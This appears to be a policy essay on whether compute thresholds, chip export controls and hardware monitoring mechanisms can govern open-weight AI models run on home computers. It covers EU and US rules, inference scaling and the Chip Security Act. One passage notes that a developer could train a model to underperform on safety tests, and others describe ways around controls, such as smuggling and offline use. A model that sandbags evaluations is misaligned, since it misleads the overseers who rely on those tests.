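The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that a developer can rebut the presumption. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose AI. This brings lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and the Act waives some of these duties for free and open-source models. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes compute used for later fine-tuning.

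To see where a home model falls, take 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for its Qwen3 series:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model's training compute, 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well above the Commission's lower threshold, but about 30% below the systemic-risk threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Quantizing the model from 64 GB to 19 GB makes it far easier to run but doesn't change the compute used to train it. Training in a 4-bit format would lower the resources each operation needs without reducing the number of operations.

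Running the model doesn't add to its training-compute total either, and the effect would be tiny if it did. An RTX 5090 generating 90 tokens per second all year would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, the card would need about 38,000 years to match the compute used in training.

The next table compares the example with estimates by Epoch AI, which labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The figure for Inkling comes from the same formula, using the 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens reported in Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026).

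| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Runs on a home computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | No | Yes, with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes, but the weights take about 64 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No, too large |
| 32-billion-parameter example | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes, weights take 19 GB |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No, too large |
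| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No, closed |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No, closed |

The models in the table that home computers can run are all below the EU training-compute threshold, and so is Kimi K2.5, which was among the best open-weight models of early 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, is just below it at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Models that run on home computers may not stay below 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Ripple Preview, which Ollama added in November according to Releasebot, is a dense model, so it uses all 65 billion of its parameters for every token. It would take about 39 GB at 4.85 bits per parameter, and a model of that size crosses 10²⁵ FLOP at 26 trillion training tokens. Mixture-of-experts models can train on far more tokens before crossing that threshold, because only the active parameters count. Even with its repeated layers, a model like Inkling 2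 Mini would need about 300 trillion tokens.

The bigger problem for a fixed threshold is that developers keep getting more capability from each FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond, while gpt-oss-20b scored 62% with 38 times less training compute. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it understates the compute needed to produce the small one.

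### Buying capability with inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a further objection to the thresholds. A reasoning model does better on many problems when it writes more tokens before answering, or makes several attempts and picks the best. In that case a user can raise a model's performance after training has ended. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

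effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (in powers of ten, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its training compute is far below every legal threshold for systemic-risk or frontier models. Ord sees no easy fix. Thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a rule that also counted inference would depend on how each user runs them. One option would be a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but that would make the rule more complicated.

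The rule of thumb is loose. Ord derives it from studies in which ten times the inference compute improved performance as much as three to ten times the training compute, and he notes that with many techniques, more inference eventually stops helping. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

One home computer would also take a long time to generate 10,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, that is 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running the 32-billion-parameter model at its ceiling of about 90 tokens per second would need 31 hours, and the AMD machine with 128 GB would need nearly nine days.

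Even this is too generous, because current models already use much of the extra inference. Artificial Analysis reports that Inkling 2 Mini generates about 152,000 tokens per index task, so its score of 20 already reflects a lot of reasoning. At an assumed home speed of 100 tokens per second, one task takes 25 minutes. Ten times as much inference would take over four hours, a hundred times 42 hours, and 10,000 times about half a year.

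Memory is also a constraint. If the 32-billion-parameter model held a single 152,000-token conversation at full precision, its cache alone would take up 40 GB, more memory than the RTX 5090 has.

Independent attempts take less time than one long chain of reasoning, since the computer can read the weights once for several attempts. Ollama has supported this on Apple chips since November, according to Releasebot. Someone with one valuable problem may also be willing to wait two days. By Ord's rule, ten times the inference has about the same effect as five times the training, which would raise the 32-billion-parameter example from 6.9 × 10²⁴ to an effective 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. The objection therefore has some force for home computers on a few hard problems with checkable answers, but much less for work that needs many answers or quick ones.

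Ord also concludes that if capability comes from heavy inference, open-weight models become both less useful and less dangerous, because each user has to pay for the computing. The slow speeds of home computers support this. Ord was considering a future in which training compute stayed near GPT-4's level. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put GPT-5 at three times that level and xAI's Grok 4 at more than twenty times. Training compute therefore still separates the largest developers from everyone else better than it would have in Ord's scenario.

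### Harm from small models

Models far below the frontier can still do damage. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research institute RAND, argues that policies focused on large amounts of compute leave this danger largely uncovered.

Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests. Puri then tracked the model size needed to reach a given average, defined as the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that reached it. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

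That trend is real, but the figure should be read with caution. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% is a modest standard. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the year in question probably ended around then. The percentile also depends on what people upload, and many small variants of one good model would lower it. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

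The second part of the study estimates how much computing power harmful campaigns would need in four areas: disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based the scale of each campaign on historical cases, measured the computation needed to generate the material on a V100, an NVIDIA data-center chip from 2017, and ran simulations to get a range. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop Mac chip, could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars secondhand, exceeded even the upper estimates.

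These estimates cover only computing power. They assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. As some evidence, Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But a campaign also needs other things, such as an audience, so cheap computing doesn't make success likely.

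Puri then asked whether regulators could set their limits lower, and compared the campaigns with five ordinary workloads: object recognition for self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, call-center transcription, spam detection and training a recommendation engine. All five needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. One biomedical experiment uses enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop legitimate work such as biomedical research.

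This comparison concerns the compute people use, so it applies most directly to limits on chips or cloud time. The legal thresholds count the compute that went into training a model, but lowering them creates a similar problem. To cover gpt-oss-20b, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would also cover Llama 2 70B, a much weaker 2023 model trained with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators would have to oversee a great many harmless models, and developers who learned to train more efficiently could still stay below the threshold.

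### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper Ord cites, support using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and only companies able to spend heavily on a training run will exceed the threshold. Ord describes the aim as covering the few potentially dangerous systems while leaving the great majority of models alone. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users.

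On this view, the lag is useful. If a dangerous new ability appears first in the largest models, the evaluations required for those models should reveal it, giving governments and companies some months to prepare before home computers can run models with the same ability. Preparation could include fixing vulnerable software or tightening access to hazardous materials. Puri also recommends this kind of resilience.

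However, a warning of 6 to 12 months gives a legislature little time to act, and the developer of the smaller model that later acquires the ability may have no duty to test for it. Gomes argues that the EU's rules organize obligations well for the developers of the most advanced models but offer few ways to regulate smaller open-weight models that people download, modify and run themselves. For example, removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that the person who does it does not become a regulated provider under the Commission's guidelines. Thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to learn what home computers will soon be able to do, but they give regulators little control over what people do with them.

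Some checks are still possible at release, however much compute was used in training. In November 2026 Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model, until outside testers had finished their safety tests, as it explained in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). With 17 billion active parameters, the model would have needed nearly 100 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, so the threshold probably didn't require the company to wait. Puri would like regulators to consider tested capabilities alongside compute, but warns that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

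Nobody has a good view of what people do with these models after release. Ollama's count of 8.9 million developers indicates the scale, but it is the company's own figure and doesn't show which models they run or how often. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that programs such as Ollama let people use models outside the cloud services where a provider could monitor them. Once a user has downloaded a model, it runs without an account or an internet connection.

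## Export controls and security mechanisms in chips

Unlike training-compute thresholds, which apply to models, export controls apply to the chips that train and run them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips require a license to export to countries such as China. BIS rates chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. Running a model at home depends more on memory, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a machine can do with Ollama.

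### How the rules rate a chip

The October 2023 rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip's rating is its operations per second multiplied by their bit length. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Many chips do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so they get the same rating at both. If a chip's ratings differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The main threshold is a rating of 4,800.

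NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,285. The H100, a data-center chip from the same year, does about 989 trillion and scores about 15,800. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the newer RTX 5090, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the card can skip half of them because they are zero. TPP excludes the gain from skipping, so the card's score is half the advertised figure, 1,676, times 4 bits, or about 6,700.

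Apple doesn't publish the operations per second needed to calculate its chips' total processing performance (TPP), so it can only be estimated roughly. If the M5 Ultra has 80 GPU cores, each doing 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle at 1.6 billion cycles per second, it does about 131 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 2,100. The true TPP would have to be more than twice as high for the Mac to reach the export-control threshold. A similar estimate for AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 gives a TPP of about 950.

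| Chip | TPP | At or above 4,800? | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | Yes | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Yes | 1.8 TB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 5,285 | Yes | 1.0 TB/s |
| Apple M5 Ultra | about 2,100 (estimate) | No | 1.2 TB/s |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | about 950 (estimate) | No | 256 GB/s |

The RTX 4090 is above the export-control threshold for total processing performance (TPP), while the Mac, with less than half the TPP, is below it. Yet the Mac is the more capable machine for running a large model at home, because it reads its memory faster and can hold about twenty times as much in it.

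The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats chips more leniently if their makers don't design or market them for data centers. A data-center chip can need a license from a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600 if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. A gaming chip is exempt below 4,800. Above that, the 2023 rule lets sellers ship gaming chips to China after notifying BIS, without a full license application. Instead of using this exception, NVIDIA designed a version of the RTX 4090 for China that stays below the threshold. The RTX 4090 D has 14,592 of the original's 16,384 processing cores, and scaling the original's TPP by the same proportion gives 4,707.

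The rules began to cover memory bandwidth later, because of the H20, a data-center chip that NVIDIA had built for the Chinese market. It had a TPP of only about 2,370 but a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so it was slow at training but fast at generating answers. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then capped chips eligible for case-by-case review for China at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS also separately controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-center chips.

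The M5 Ultra has less than a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, and the RTX 5090 has less than half. None of these rules depends on memory capacity.

### Checking a chip after its sale

An export license controls a sale, but the chip can move afterwards. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its firmware that help verify or enforce rules on where the chip is or how people use it.

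The simplest of them checks location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer. A late reply proves much less, since a busy network can also cause a delay. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one.

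*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares location pings with the alternatives on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that the most robust feasible system would combine pings with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates pings above inventory software and inspections by mail or video, and finds that they cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. It recommends that companies be allowed to try different methods before BIS settles on any, and that a certified third party run the servers.

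Overall, they conclude that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But the checks also have serious limitations that they think policymakers have neglected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a more optimistic earlier estimate by Brass and Aarne, who put the cost of setting up and maintaining several dozen landmark servers at under $1 million over several years. That covers only the servers, and a full system would also need inspectors and people to investigate the leads.

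Petrie and colleagues proposed a much broader system in 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). As Ansari describes it, each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors the instructions and data going in and out. This guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run and sign a record of the total, which a regulator could compare with a legal threshold. It could also confirm which data a developer used, or that certain operations did not take place. If a licensing system were added, the chip would run certain workloads only while it held a valid permit, which several governments might have to approve jointly.

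A location check can therefore support a rule about where chips go, while FlexHEG could support rules about what people compute with them. But only location checks are close to use. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Software-based location checks are at the second level, "near-term", and FlexHEG is at the third, for mechanisms that need research and development. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version will work but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has yet published how much a chip would slow down if a second processor had to check all its traffic.

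### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to the annual defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a regular audit at the customer's site, a regular statement from a trusted company that still controls the chips, a location ping, or another method the department finds convincing.

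The June text gives the department no authority to require kill switches, geofencing that stops a chip from working in certain places, or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much, but it would first have to send Congress a quantitative justification. FlexHEG, with its second processor and permits, goes far beyond what this version would require.

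The June 2026 text of the bill excludes gaming cards and Macs, whatever their TPP. It starts from an export classification that includes the RTX 4090, because of that card's TPP of 5,285. But it then excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", and requires the department to keep adjusting the definition so that only data-center products remain. Since the test is how the maker designs and markets the product, a gaming card that someone installs in a data center would seem to be excluded too. In 2025 the trade press had reported that the bill would cover high-end gaming cards, which made sense if the export classification alone decided coverage, while the bill's supporters said they were aiming at data-center chips.

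In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, however, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its software for tracking their processors.

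Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is a self-described non-expert's reading of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It objects to the bill's long deadlines and to its provision for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. The June version kept the one-year deadline but weakened the department's duty from acting as far as practicable to acting only as far as its own recommendations went.

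The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills, including the Chip Security Act. As of December 5, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the exclusion of gaming cards could still change.

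One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090 also uses the Blackwell design, so whether the ban affects gamers depends on how the final bill defines the banned chips.

### Why these measures barely touch home computers

The Chip Security Act would have little effect on people who run models at home, even if Congress passed it without the exclusion. Its requirement applies when a company exports a chip or moves it within a foreign country, so it would not affect cards already in people's PCs, which stay useful for years, or any card in the United States.

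NVIDIA is also only one of several suppliers. A buyer who couldn't get an RTX 5090 could choose a Mac or an AMD machine with more memory and a TPP far below 4,800. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 would cover the M5 Ultra, if the estimate above is right, but not the AMD machine, which can run a compressed 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Puri found that chips outside the controls were enough for the small-scale harms RAND studied.

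Another problem with location checks is that they rely on pinging the chip over the internet, while Ollama can run offline. A rule could treat chips that don't respond as suspicious, but many home computers don't respond simply because their owners have switched them off. Even a perfect location check would show only where a computer is, not which model its owner is running or why.

### Controls aimed at scale

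Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls are aimed at large clusters of chips rather than home computers. Training a frontier model or running a very large number of AI agents at once takes thousands of connected chips. Controls that slow the building of such clusters can succeed even if they don't cover any gaming PCs.

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 takes this approach. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power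 to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, in one data center or in several that operate as a single system.

That is about 760 H100s, 1,800 RTX 5090s or, by the estimate above, 5,700 of Apple's M5 Ultras. A cluster of that size could do at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a typical figure for training, it would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. One RTX 5090 at the same efficiency would take about 1,900 years.

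In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed a much lower threshold in a draft treaty. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that international monitors can inspect. That is a combined TPP of about 253,000, nearly fifty times lower than the BIS threshold. Reaching it would still take 38 RTX 5090s, and the cards alone would cost more than $240,000 at September's lowest asking price. So even a treaty meant to stop frontier development worldwide would not restrict an ordinary enthusiast's machine.

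The argument from scale is stronger for training than for agents. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are slow. Ansari notes that startups have nevertheless trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that this progress weakens any control based on how chips connect. Agents hardly need a connection between machines. The 760 H100s at the BIS threshold have about 1,400 times the memory bandwidth of one RTX 5090, so 1,400 of these gaming cards in separate homes could in principle read small models' weights just as fast. They couldn't run the largest models, and a data center serving many agents at once would get more output from the same bandwidth. But a large group of weaker agents on scattered home computers would not trigger a threshold that applies to data centers.

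### What it would cost to include consumer chips

Governments could try to close this gap by extending the controls to consumer chips. Ansari's ratings suggest that enforcement would be the first difficulty. Most mechanisms that already work depend on large sites or intermediaries. Cloud providers, for example, can check customers' identities, record chip use and suspend accounts, but they can't see what happens on computers that people own. Inspectors can visit data centers, but inspecting millions of homes would take too much labor.

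Electricity use doesn't help identify AI work on home computers either. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An RTX 5090 running at its full 575 watts uses 13.8 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as a small electric heater, and a video game can load the card much as a language model does. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but that would be far too inaccurate for home use. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless users, and Ollama's 8.9 million developers were all harmless, it would flag 445,000 of them.

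Monitoring how people use models would also intrude on them far more than monitoring large training runs does. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways of governing models while they are in use and finds that 15 already rely on technology that commercial providers have in production. But those ratings are for models that large companies serve, and Ansari treats home use as a gap in their coverage. The finding also assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill. At home the same person runs and uses the model, so no company can keep records or refuse a request.

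To fill that role, a government would need monitoring software on the computer itself. Ansari points out that checking individual queries affects privacy much more directly than checking training runs, and that the law on such checks is less developed than the technology. People often choose local models so that nobody else sees their medical questions or company documents. A monitor on every machine would take that benefit away from all users to find a few dangerous ones.

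The cost to trade is harder to estimate. According to Faisal, NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, which gives some idea of the sales one company could lose in one country if controls were extended to such chips. Foreign buyers might also avoid American products that the US government could track or switch off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown even for data-center chips, because many states would not accept another country having that power over their computers. With consumer chips, the same worry would extend to every laptop, and manufacturers outside the controls could market their products as free of tracking and remote shutdown.

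Any benefit would also arrive late. Aarne and colleagues, whose estimate Ansari cites, expect on-chip metering to take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Their estimate is for AI chips in data centers, which owners replace fairly quickly. On that schedule, controlled chips would become common in five and a half to eight years. Home computers sold in the meantime would still run whatever models their owners had already downloaded.
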